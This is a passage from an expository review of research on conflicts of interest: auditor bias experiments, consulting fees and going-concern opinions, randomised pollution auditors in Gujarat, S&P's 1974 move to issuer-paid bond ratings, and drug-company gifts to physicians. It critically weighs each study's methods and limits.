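In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. One group received a fixed $9. A second received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the sale price moved in their side's favour. A third received $3 plus $0 to $10 in "future business", which the buyer or seller could award after the negotiation at no personal cost.

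The form of pay had no significant effect on the gap between the two sides' private valuations, although Moore and colleagues had predicted that agents with more money at stake would be more biased. Even agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their own side, though they had nothing to gain from doing so and could lose a $3 bonus.

Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than any payment did, which complicates the claim that money causes the bias. They also suggest that someone who can think "I only said it for the money" has less need to start believing it. If so, an obvious bribe might corrupt a person's beliefs less than a friendly working relationship would.

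But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of pay. It had 56 agents in six groups of about nine. Their answers varied so widely that a comparison of the bias under two forms of pay has a margin of error of roughly $8 million, about as large as the gap between buyers' and sellers' agents. Performance pay could have added several million dollars of bias without producing a significant result. The agents also had very little money at stake. An agent who moved the price by $3 million earned $1.50, and the private valuation couldn't affect the price.

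The evidence that personal closeness matters is no better. In the third experiment every agent received a fixed $9. Some never met the person they worked for, some sat beside them and only exchanged papers, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Which side the agent was on reliably mattered, but these differences in contact had no significant effect on the bias. Agents who stayed anonymous showed a bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.11).

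In the third experiment, the buyers and sellers, who had a financial stake in the price, also gave private valuations. These differed by $7.4 million, compared with $5.2 million for the fixed-fee agents. A personal stake may add to the effect of taking a side, but Moore and colleagues didn't test the difference between these two gaps, and the buyers and sellers also had to negotiate.

These experiments therefore support the claim that working for a party biases sincere judgment, but they don't settle whether a bigger stake makes the bias worse. Real auditors can't take performance pay from audit clients, because rules issued in 2006 by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, ban contingent fees, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But they can hope for more work, as agents in the future-business group could. Only 17% of those agents endorsed the valuation without changes, compared with about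 half in the other groups, and in two-thirds of their revisions they recommended a more extreme figure. They seem to have been trying to impress the person who could reward them. Even this is uncertain, because the printed chi-squared statistic for the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, not the reported value below 0.05, though a separate regression did find a significant effect.

### Client pressure in accounting experiments

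In an experiment reported in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method. They gave some auditors a standard that justified the method if an amount could be "reasonably estimated", and gave others a standard that justified it if the amount could not be.

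One accounting standard might let a shop record sales immediately if it can reasonably estimate how many customers will return their goods. Another might make it record a loss from a lawsuit immediately if it can reasonably estimate the damages. A shop that wants to report higher profits will hope that it can reasonably estimate the returns but not the damages.

Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied engagement risk, roughly the danger that the client will get the audit firm into trouble. The auditors allowed the aggressive method when the risk was moderate and required conservative reporting when it was high. In both cases, they interpreted the same two words in the standard to support the choice their incentives favoured. This is close to what Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts, though the experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their own interpretations. The result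 also supports the economists, since auditors became stricter when leniency looked dangerous, but their stricter reading of the standard wasn't necessarily more accurate.

Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditors' Assessment*, studied auditors' commitment to reaching the client's preferred conclusion and the effect of having them assess the quality of the accounting. Later researchers cite this paper, along with Hackenbrack and Nelson, for the view that client pressure has more effect where GAAP leaves latitude over the amount.

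Client pressure can make auditors either more lenient or stricter. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment by Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio with 144 experienced German auditors. In one version, the client's managers mentioned merger talks but made no explicit request. In another, they told the auditor to waive further corrections and linked the auditor's future with the company to the merger's success. Explicit pressure led to smaller proposed corrections on average. But auditors who felt the pressure was intense enough to threaten their self-image as independent professionals responded by proposing larger ones. Auditors who identified more with the client proposed smaller corrections.

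An auditor acting purely from calculated self-interest should respond most to an explicit threat of losing the client. Sincere bias better explains why auditors would resist heavy pressure but be lenient towards a client they identify with. Koch and Salterio measured auditors' identification with the client but could not assign it directly, so auditors who are already lenient may simply be the kind who identify with clients.

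Colleagues can increase or reduce an auditor's bias. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein called objectivity "psychologically impossible" for auditors under existing arrangements in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997). King tested this with 44 pairs of students in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (2000). In each pair, a "manager" chose how much to steal from investors and an "auditor" chose how much fraud to expect. Some managers could send reassuring messages and behave honestly in the early rounds. Their auditors trusted them more, and these managers stole more. The extra trust disappeared when the auditors had met as a group and knew that the one with the highest damages would be named to the others.

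King's result is a useful correction to the word "impossible". It is less convincing as evidence about financial bias, because misplaced trust in a plausible manager might simply be gullibility. Each condition also had only eleven pairs, and an audit firm may not encourage the kind of group loyalty that King's students felt. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge Management's Preferred Accounting* reports an experiment in which auditors who served clients better were less willing to challenge them when the instructions framed good service as a sign of commitment, but not when they framed it as progress towards a goal.

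Auditors are sometimes lenient for reasons that have little to do with the client's money. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting after reporting a serious weakness in the client's financial controls, as if having been strict entitled them to some leniency. Reminding them of the goal of audit quality reduced the effect.

### Consulting fees and going-concern opinions

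Audit firms also sell their clients other services. Writing for Florida International University, accounting researcher Kannan Raghunandan divides these into tax work, general consulting, and audit-related work such as checks before a merger. Critics feared that an auditor with a large consulting contract would be reluctant to upset the client. In 2000 the SEC began requiring most public companies to disclose the non-audit services they bought from their auditors, which gave researchers the data to investigate this concern.

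One group of studies uses accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet appeared as cash. Managers can raise profits by being optimistic about accruals, so researchers estimate a normal level and treat any excess as a sign of manipulation. Hope and Langli (2007) describe the resulting dispute in *Auditor independence in a private firm and low litigation risk setting*. Frankel and colleagues reported in 2002 that companies buying more non-audit services showed more signs of manipulation. But unusual accruals can come from an unusual year as well as from a lenient auditor, and Ashbaugh and colleagues found in 2003 that the link disappeared once they accounted for company performance.

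Going-concern warnings, in which auditors state doubt that a company can stay in business, are a cleaner measure of bias. The auditor decides whether to issue one, anyone can see the decision, and troubled companies badly want to avoid the warning. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined 1,158 financially distressed American companies and found that auditors earning more from non-audit services were no less likely to issue the warning. It also found no link with audit fees or total fees.

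Other results mostly agree. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no link between non-audit fees and the warnings among struggling manufacturers. Companies paying higher *audit* fees received more warnings, not fewer as they would if fees simply bought favorable opinions, although riskier companies probably need more audit work and so pay more. Hope and Langli cite a similar null result from Australia, and two smaller studies, from Australia and Britain, that found signs of leniency. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (2023), a structured review of the archival research on this long-running dispute, treats actual audit quality and outsiders' perceptions of it as separate questions.

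On balance, the archival studies give little support to the claim that auditors regularly issue clean opinions to failing companies because of large consulting fees. The studies are less informative about smaller concessions. An auditor could be strict about going-concern opinions, which are rare and very visible, and still be lenient about when a client counts membership fees as revenue.

### Reputation and liability

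DeFond and colleagues think that auditors' fear of being sued and losing their reputation explains the result, much as DeAngelo's model predicts. Lawsuits are a real threat to auditors. After the discount chain Phar-Mor collapsed in 1992, a jury found Coopers & Lybrand, its former auditors, liable to investors on fraud charges. The firm had missed $985 million of overstated earnings.

Unlike real auditors, none of the participants in the laboratory studies risked a lawsuit. This is a serious objection, and Moore and colleagues call the missing threat of punishment perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real audits. They answer that penalties are distant and uncertain while the client's displeasure is immediate, and that there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out exactly. The second point is right, but auditors could then be too strict as often as too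 lenient.

Liability can also limit the effects of bias that people don't notice in themselves. A firm that fears lawsuits can have a second partner review the file, and a manager who fears prison may never propose an aggressive figure. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, similarly argues that the moral seduction paper underrated how recent reforms changed the behaviour of clients as well as auditors. He wanted more research before further changes. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their reply addresses what to do under uncertainty but does not rebut Nelson's point about clients.

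Displeasing a client may also harm auditors less than the theory assumes. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) collected experienced auditors' recollections of disputes with management. In most disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, the auditors recalled that the relationship was unharmed or grew stronger, though their memories are probably flattering. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, had members of audit committees, which formally choose the auditor, pick between hypothetical auditors with different strengths. The members gave accuracy the most weight. A strong committee may also help during the audit. Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder (2018), in *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion*, found that audit partners and senior managers judged less well when the client had already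 announced its profits, unless the audit committee was strong.

Hope and Langli studied private companies in Norway, where auditors have little to fear from lawsuits or lost reputation. If those fears keep auditors honest, fees should influence them more there. Norway had only 40 court cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005, and courts found against the auditor in three of the twelve that concerned annual accounts and audit reports. Audit failures at private companies also attract less attention. Yet across tens of thousands of company accounts, and hundreds of thousands in some tests, auditors earning higher fees were no less likely to issue going-concern or other modified opinions.

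Hope and Langli infer that professional ethics and the value of a reputation for integrity must also play a part. They may be right, but the result weakens the explanation DeFond and colleagues gave for their own null finding. If the threat was preventing leniency, some leniency should have appeared once most of the threat was removed.

The fee studies may have missed a bias that all their auditors shared, because every one of them worked for the company whose accounts were under review. If working for a client shifts an auditor's judgment regardless of the fee, all of them would be biased to a similar degree, and comparing large fees with small ones would not reveal the bias. The agents valuing E-Settle showed this pattern, as their valuations differed widely between the two sides but the form of their pay had no detectable effect. To detect a shared bias, researchers need to compare client-paid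 auditors with auditors whom the company neither chose nor paid, as economists later did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

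## Changing who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat and bond rating agencies

Gujarat, in western India, has about 5% of the country's people, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. With the board's permission, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues stopped about half the factories in two industrial regions from choosing or paying their auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

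### The old system

Auditors visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gas, and sent the results to the factory and the board. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. The board also punished polluters fairly often. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or power cut off at about a tenth of the factories in the sample.

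Even so, regulators, auditors and factories told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

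### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
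3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

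Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

### False readings and real emissions

The legal limit for suspended dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

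| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| All pollutants: extra readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |

(The last two figures under the new rules come from subtracting the estimated effect of the reform from the old-rules figure.)

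False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Advance notice of audits may explain part of the gap under the old rules, but it can't explain why the gap shrank. Factories knew the audit dates and could run their filters for the day, so an honest auditor might have recorded less pollution than a surprise visitor would find. But factories under the new rules also knew the dates, and had more reason to clean up for a strict auditor.

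Differences between the auditors in the two groups cannot explain the result either. Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2009, and fifteen did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. In one common measure of organic waste, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and factories discharging without further treatment averaged 191. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for some of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14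 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This makes sense, since accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of severe punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

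### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. The auditors may have become more honest because the factory no longer chose them, because it no longer paid them, because the fee now covered the work, or because someone might check their work. The experiment can't separate these causes, so the 80% fall doesn't measure the effect of changing only who pays.

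Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would fail without the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. If the regulator assigned auditors but did not change their fee, it might still not cover the cost of sampling. Back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still helped auditors get hired.

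When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues attribute this jump to accuracy pay. But the researchers also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been and reassigned them to factories, so accuracy pay may not fully explain the jump.

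They also found tentative signs that, after a recent back-check, auditors reported more accurately at factories that still chose and paid their own auditors under the old rules. If the result is right, the risk of getting caught can improve reporting even when the payer stays the same.

### Deliberate shading at the legal limit

The Gujarat readings were bunched just below the limit, where they would satisfy the board without looking suspiciously good. This pattern suggests deliberate misreporting much more than unconscious bias. In the laboratory experiments on auditors, people estimating an uncertain figure drifted towards their client's side. A similar drift in Gujarat would probably have lowered readings by varying amounts, so that a factory at twice the limit might have come out at 1.7 times the limit.

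The back-checks also found more very low dust readings than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors skipped the sampling and wrote down a safe number, which would make a clean factory look dirtier than it was. An auditor who sincerely leaned towards the client would have no reason to do that. The low price of audits also suggests that some auditors skipped the sampling.

The auditors' response to the new rules supports the same conclusion. They reported more honestly once it paid to do so, whereas the agents who valued E-Settle still favoured their own side when offered a bonus for accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, because the Gujarat auditors had more money at stake and no longer worked for the factory.

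The researchers didn't ask auditors what they privately believed, and some may have convinced themselves that their clients were basically clean. The audit system was also 13 years old when the experiment began in 2009. According to moral seduction theory, small, sincere concessions can grow into fraud, so the first auditors may have been more honest than those in the experiment. But the researchers didn't test this, and the simpler explanation is that factories were buying false reports.

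### Adoption in Gujarat and elsewhere

The board made parts of the reform permanent policy. In 2015, it issued guidelines requiring auditors to be randomly assigned, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that worked with the board on the experiment. The guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee.

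The evidence that the reform spread is weaker. 3ie reports that the findings informed the US Environmental Protection Agency and discussions in India, both at national level and among other state pollution boards. This falls well short of another regulator adopting the scheme. J-PAL and 3ie also have some reason to present the study's influence favourably, since J-PAL helped run it and 3ie helped pay for it.

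New guidelines don't guarantee that audits will stay accurate. Duflo and colleagues measured only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. On these figures, the reform would probably be worth having even if it became somewhat less effective.

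### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to C or D. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, produce at least 95% of corporate bond ratings, according to Penn State. Investors used to pay for ratings, but now the issuer, the company that sells the bond, pays. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

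Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to test whether the payer affects the rating. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If *S* is S&P's rating of a bond and *M* is Moody's, the estimated effect of the switch is

(*S* − *M*) after July 1974, minus (*S* − *M*) before.

A recession that worried both agencies equally would lower *S* and *M* together and leave the result unchanged.

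Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards S&P's rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. In a 2011 summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. These figures imply a typical bond issue of about $51 million.

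S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it could expect a higher fee or where the issuer's credit was weaker. If S&P had become more optimistic about every company, all its ratings should have risen. The pattern makes a commercial explanation more likely, but several others remain possible.

### Better information, shopping and regulation

The higher ratings may have been more accurate. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* compares S&P with Moody's, which was already charging issuers, so the gap between their ratings can't show whether S&P had been too harsh or became too generous. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that S&P had been too harsh. An issuer that hires an agency may share private information with it. The study found that optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that after the change these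 agencies became better at predicting default relative to investor-paid ones.

This explanation is a serious challenge to calling the rise a bias. It fits the earlier finding about companies with weak credit, since private information is probably most useful there. It explains the link with higher expected fees less well, unless companies that paid more also shared more information. Better information and a wish to please the issuer could both have raised the ratings.

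Selection is another possibility. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes "rating shopping", in which a company approaches several agencies and hires the one that offers the best rating. If companies after 1974 paid S&P mainly when they expected a good rating, S&P's average rating could have risen without any analyst changing a judgment. Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same bond doesn't remove this problem, because the comparison includes only bonds that both agencies rated.

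Regulation was changing too. Smith and Wright's *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* traces how the SEC developed a category of nationally recognised rating agencies between 1971 and 1975. Official recognition makes a good rating more valuable. The comparison with Moody's removes this influence only if recognition affected both agencies equally.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou found that ratings from Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay, were less strict and less accurate than S&P's, but stricter than Fitch's and at least as accurate as Fitch's. The agencies differ in much more than who pays them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of who pays, but it does suggest that charging investors is not enough to produce good ratings.

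Investors may also want inflated ratings. Rules often limit how many low-rated bonds an institution can hold, so an institution that wants a high-yielding bond gains if the bond's rating goes up. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which fits this concern.

Other comparisons support the commercial explanation. Agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever type of security was earning them the most revenue, according to research summarised by the Review of Finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the teams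 predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had staff who could assess the securities more accurately, though the ratings team may still have believed its own figures.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, thinks that incompetence was the larger problem. New subprime mortgage bonds almost vanished after mid-2007, so S&P could win hardly any new fees by inflating their ratings. Yet in July 2008 it still rated as investment grade 39 of 257 bonds that analysts at UBS expected to become worthless, and all 257 did. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit after decades of not needing it.

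The example shows that bad ratings can outlast the fees that encouraged them, but not that the analysts lacked skill. A downgrade would also have meant admitting that the original rating was wrong, which people are often slow to do. Lucas measures S&P against UBS forecasts that he helped write, although later defaults proved those forecasts right.

### Random assignment for rating agencies

Some critics want to assign rating agencies at random and pay them from the money a bond raises, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's. Lucas objects that removing agencies' reason to inflate ratings does not give them a reason to make ratings accurate. This is a good objection to random assignment alone, but Gujarat's reform also included back-checks and, during the experiment, a bonus for accuracy.

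Those parts would be harder to copy for bond ratings. A second team can re-measure a factory's waste water within days, but proving a rating wrong may take years, and a sound bond can still default through bad luck. For company audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time.

The two cases are good evidence that who pays affects what professionals report outside the laboratory, where they have careers and reputations to protect. Neither case establishes that the bias was unconscious. In Gujarat, much of the misreporting was probably deliberate. Rating a bond leaves more room for sincere bias than reading a gauge does, but S&P's ratings could also have risen because managers knowingly pressured analysts, or because the analysts had learned more about the issuers. The published ratings from the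 1970s don't show what the analysts privately believed.

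## Drug company gifts and what physicians prescribe

Drug companies buy American physicians lunches and flights and pay them for lectures and advice, but don't openly pay them to prescribe the companies' products. Physicians remain free to choose whichever drug seems best. These payments look much less like fees for a judgment than payments to auditors or rating agencies do, and many physicians seem to regard them as harmless.

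### What companies pay for

Much of the contact between drug companies and physicians happens through sales representatives. A visit typically lasts two to five minutes and covers one to three drugs, according to *Are Physicians Easy Marks*. The representative talks about doses, benefits and side effects, not always accurately, and often leaves free samples or a small gift. In 2002 companies spent an estimated $5.8 billion on these visits in the United States and gave out samples worth $11.5 billion at retail prices. Companies also buy meals, cover travel to conferences, and pay physicians to speak or consult.

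Since August 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report such payments to a federal database, Open Payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the database, and anyone can look up a physician in it by name. Companies reported $14.67 billion for 2025, according to CMS's *Data Overview*, but $9.50 billion was for research and $1.25 billion was the value of shares and other ownership interests. The remaining $3.92 billion, which CMS calls general payments, includes the meals, travel and fees. The recipients included 667,898 physicians, as well as nurses, physician assistants and teaching hospitals.

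Most physicians who take money receive little. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) matched the 2013 payment records to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. About 47% of the prescribers had received something. The average was $1,750 but the median was only $138, so a few must have received very large sums. *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type* (Sayed, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examined the payments from 2013 to 2022. According to HealthDay's summary, *U.S. Doctors Received Industry Payments of $12.13 Billion From 2013 to 2022* (2024), 57.1% of physicians received payments, and the median payment was $48.

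The database has gaps. In 2026 a company can leave out an item worth less than $13.82 unless the recipient's total for the year passes $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. Residents, who are physicians still in training, don't appear at all. Companies report their own payments, and physicians can dispute an entry before publication. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) lists four completed audits and no fines for that fiscal year. Most other countries have less data. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* notes that industry associations run most payment databases abroad and often let physicians opt out. In the United Kingdom, only an estimated 55% of payments appear under an individual's name.

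### How a lunch could change a prescription

If physicians weighed bribes the way DeAngelo's auditor weighs the loss of a client, a $20 lunch would not influence them. Dana points out in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest* that professional guidelines follow this reasoning when they focus on gifts of substantial value. Dana quotes a physician who wrote in 1990 that doctors were "above sacrificing their self-esteem for penlights".

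A lunch could influence what a physician prescribes without being a bribe. People tend to return favours, and a physician can do so by hearing the representative out or trying the drug on the next suitable patient. When several drugs do much the same job, the physician may also think first of the one they heard about recently. Regular visits turn the representative into an acquaintance, who is awkward to keep refusing. A physician would know that something was wrong if offered cash, but a lunch doesn't raise the same suspicion.

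Motivated reasoning may add to this. According to Dana, people ask whether they can believe a claim they want to be true, but whether they must believe one they want to be false. A physician who likes a company's representative might hold a trial of the company's drug to a lower standard than a trial of a rival's drug, while feeling equally careful about both.

These mechanisms are all plausible, but the studies of prescribing do little to separate them, because a sponsored lunch usually combines food, a sales pitch and time getting to know the sales representative.

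### What physicians believe about their own prescribing

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, compared what physicians said with what their hospital used. Drug companies had offered physicians free trips to popular resorts for symposia on two drugs available only by infusion to hospital patients. Orlowski and Wateska interviewed ten physicians invited to each symposium, and most said such a trip would not alter their prescribing. According to Dana, all but one of the 20 said this before they went.

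The pharmacy's records covered 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of the other rose from 34 to 87. Large hospitals elsewhere did not show the same pattern over the period.

The increases are large and the physicians' prediction looks badly wrong, but the companies didn't choose their guests at random, and pharmacy stock records show what a hospital used, not who prescribed it. The trips also included lectures. A physician who changed practice because of a lecture could truthfully say that the beach didn't cause the change, even though the beach may be why they attended the lecture.

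In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues surveyed first- and second-year residents at one university programme, and 105 of 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said that industry promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were unaffected. As a group, the residents can't be right about both themselves and other physicians. They may have underestimated their own susceptibility or exaggerated everyone else's, and the survey alone can't show which.

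The residents' judgments of particular gifts suggest why small ones cause so little concern. The median resident approved of all the inexpensive items but only 60% of the expensive ones. Educational value made much less difference, with approval of 80% for educational items and 75% for the others. Disapproval also had little effect on behaviour. All 13 residents who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had taken them.

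Other surveys show a similar gap between how physicians see themselves and how they see their colleagues. In a 2006 survey by Morgan and colleagues, cited by Dana, physicians considered four gifts, from a drug sample to a well-paid consultancy, and rated themselves less likely than their colleagues to be swayed by each. Dana argues that this happens because people search their own thoughts for bias and find none, but judge a colleague by the situation, such as being given a free lunch.

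In *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry, Their Perceptions, and the Effects* (Lieb and Scheurich, 2014), 42% of 160 German doctors believed that representatives' visits affected their prescribing. Only 11.5% of the doctors contacted had completed the survey, so the true figure could be quite different. Doctors could also easily deny an influence they were aware of, since these surveys offered no reward for accurate answers. The Steinman survey was confidential, though, so it is less likely that most of the 61% were hiding an influence they knew about.

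### Hardship as a reason to accept

A physician with doubts about a gift may still find a reason to take it. In 2008 Brian Palmer, a former president of a medical students' association, told a National Academies committee that trainees were overworked and deep in debt, and that the industry had learned to tell them they deserved a treat. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein tested this idea in 2009 with 301 residents in paediatrics and family medicine.

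The residents thought they were answering a short survey about quality of life and values. Sah and Loewenstein randomly assigned each of them one of three versions. The first opened with questions about how acceptable various dealings with industry were, mixed with other questions to hide the purpose. The second began with questions about working hours, sleep, salary and debt. The third added a possible excuse by asking residents whether they agreed that stagnant pay and rising debt justified accepting gifts.

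| | Residents | Found gifts acceptable | Average acceptability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 60 | 21.7% | 2.86 |
| Reminder of sacrifices | 120 | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| Reminder and suggested excuse | 121 | 60.3% | 3.44 |

The effect looks larger in the percentages than in the averages, which moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. Still, a few questions about sleep and debt made residents noticeably more tolerant of gifts. Residents were randomly assigned, so selection can't explain the difference.

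Only 6% of the residents called their working conditions bad or very bad. Sah and Loewenstein shifted these ratings by changing the answer options in questions about salary and sleep. Some residents chose their salary from a scale that started with "$0-$100k", which put all of them near the bottom, and others from a scale whose top option was $50,000 or more. The sleep scales worked the same way. Half of the first group rated their conditions as okay or worse, compared with 37% of the second.

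Most residents rejected the suggested excuse, yet acceptance of gifts rose mainly among those who rejected it. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that such people are especially vulnerable, and that the justification may work unconsciously. These conclusions go slightly beyond the data. In all three groups, residents who accepted the excuse already approved of gifts, so their acceptance had less room to rise. More residents also agreed with the excuse when it came right after the reminders (47%, against 30% in the group without them), so those who rejected it weren't fully comparable across groups.

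The experiment measured stated attitudes, not whether anyone took a gift or prescribed differently afterwards. It is good evidence about how physicians come to accept gifts, but it provides no direct evidence of their effect on prescribing.

### Single meals and prescribing rates

To study whether gifts affect prescribing, researchers have mostly compared physicians who received drug company payments with physicians who did not. The best-known comparison is *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues. It covers 279,669 physicians, each of whom had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions in one of four drug classes, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain*. In each class, DeJong and colleagues picked the most-prescribed brand-name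 drug and looked for payments that promoted it. They found 63,524 such payments, of which 95% were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing a drug are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing something else. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in the other. The table shows the ratios for physicians who had received a single meal.

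| Drug and class | Average share of its class | Odds ratio, one meal | Share the ratio would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor), statins | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic), beta-blockers | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (Benicar), blood pressure drugs | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), antidepressants | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

(The last column applies the odds ratio to the average share, as a rough guide to size.)

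Some of these differences are large in relative terms, but in absolute terms they come to about 1.4 extra prescriptions per hundred for rosuvastatin, 2.2 for nebivolol, and fewer than one for each of the others. The difference is small for any one physician, but it adds up when a company buys one lunch each for tens of thousands of them. Physicians who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

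DeJong and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. One reason for caution is that the payment records run from August to December 2013, but the prescriptions cover the whole year. A lunch in November can't have caused a prescription in March, although earlier, unrecorded lunches might have.

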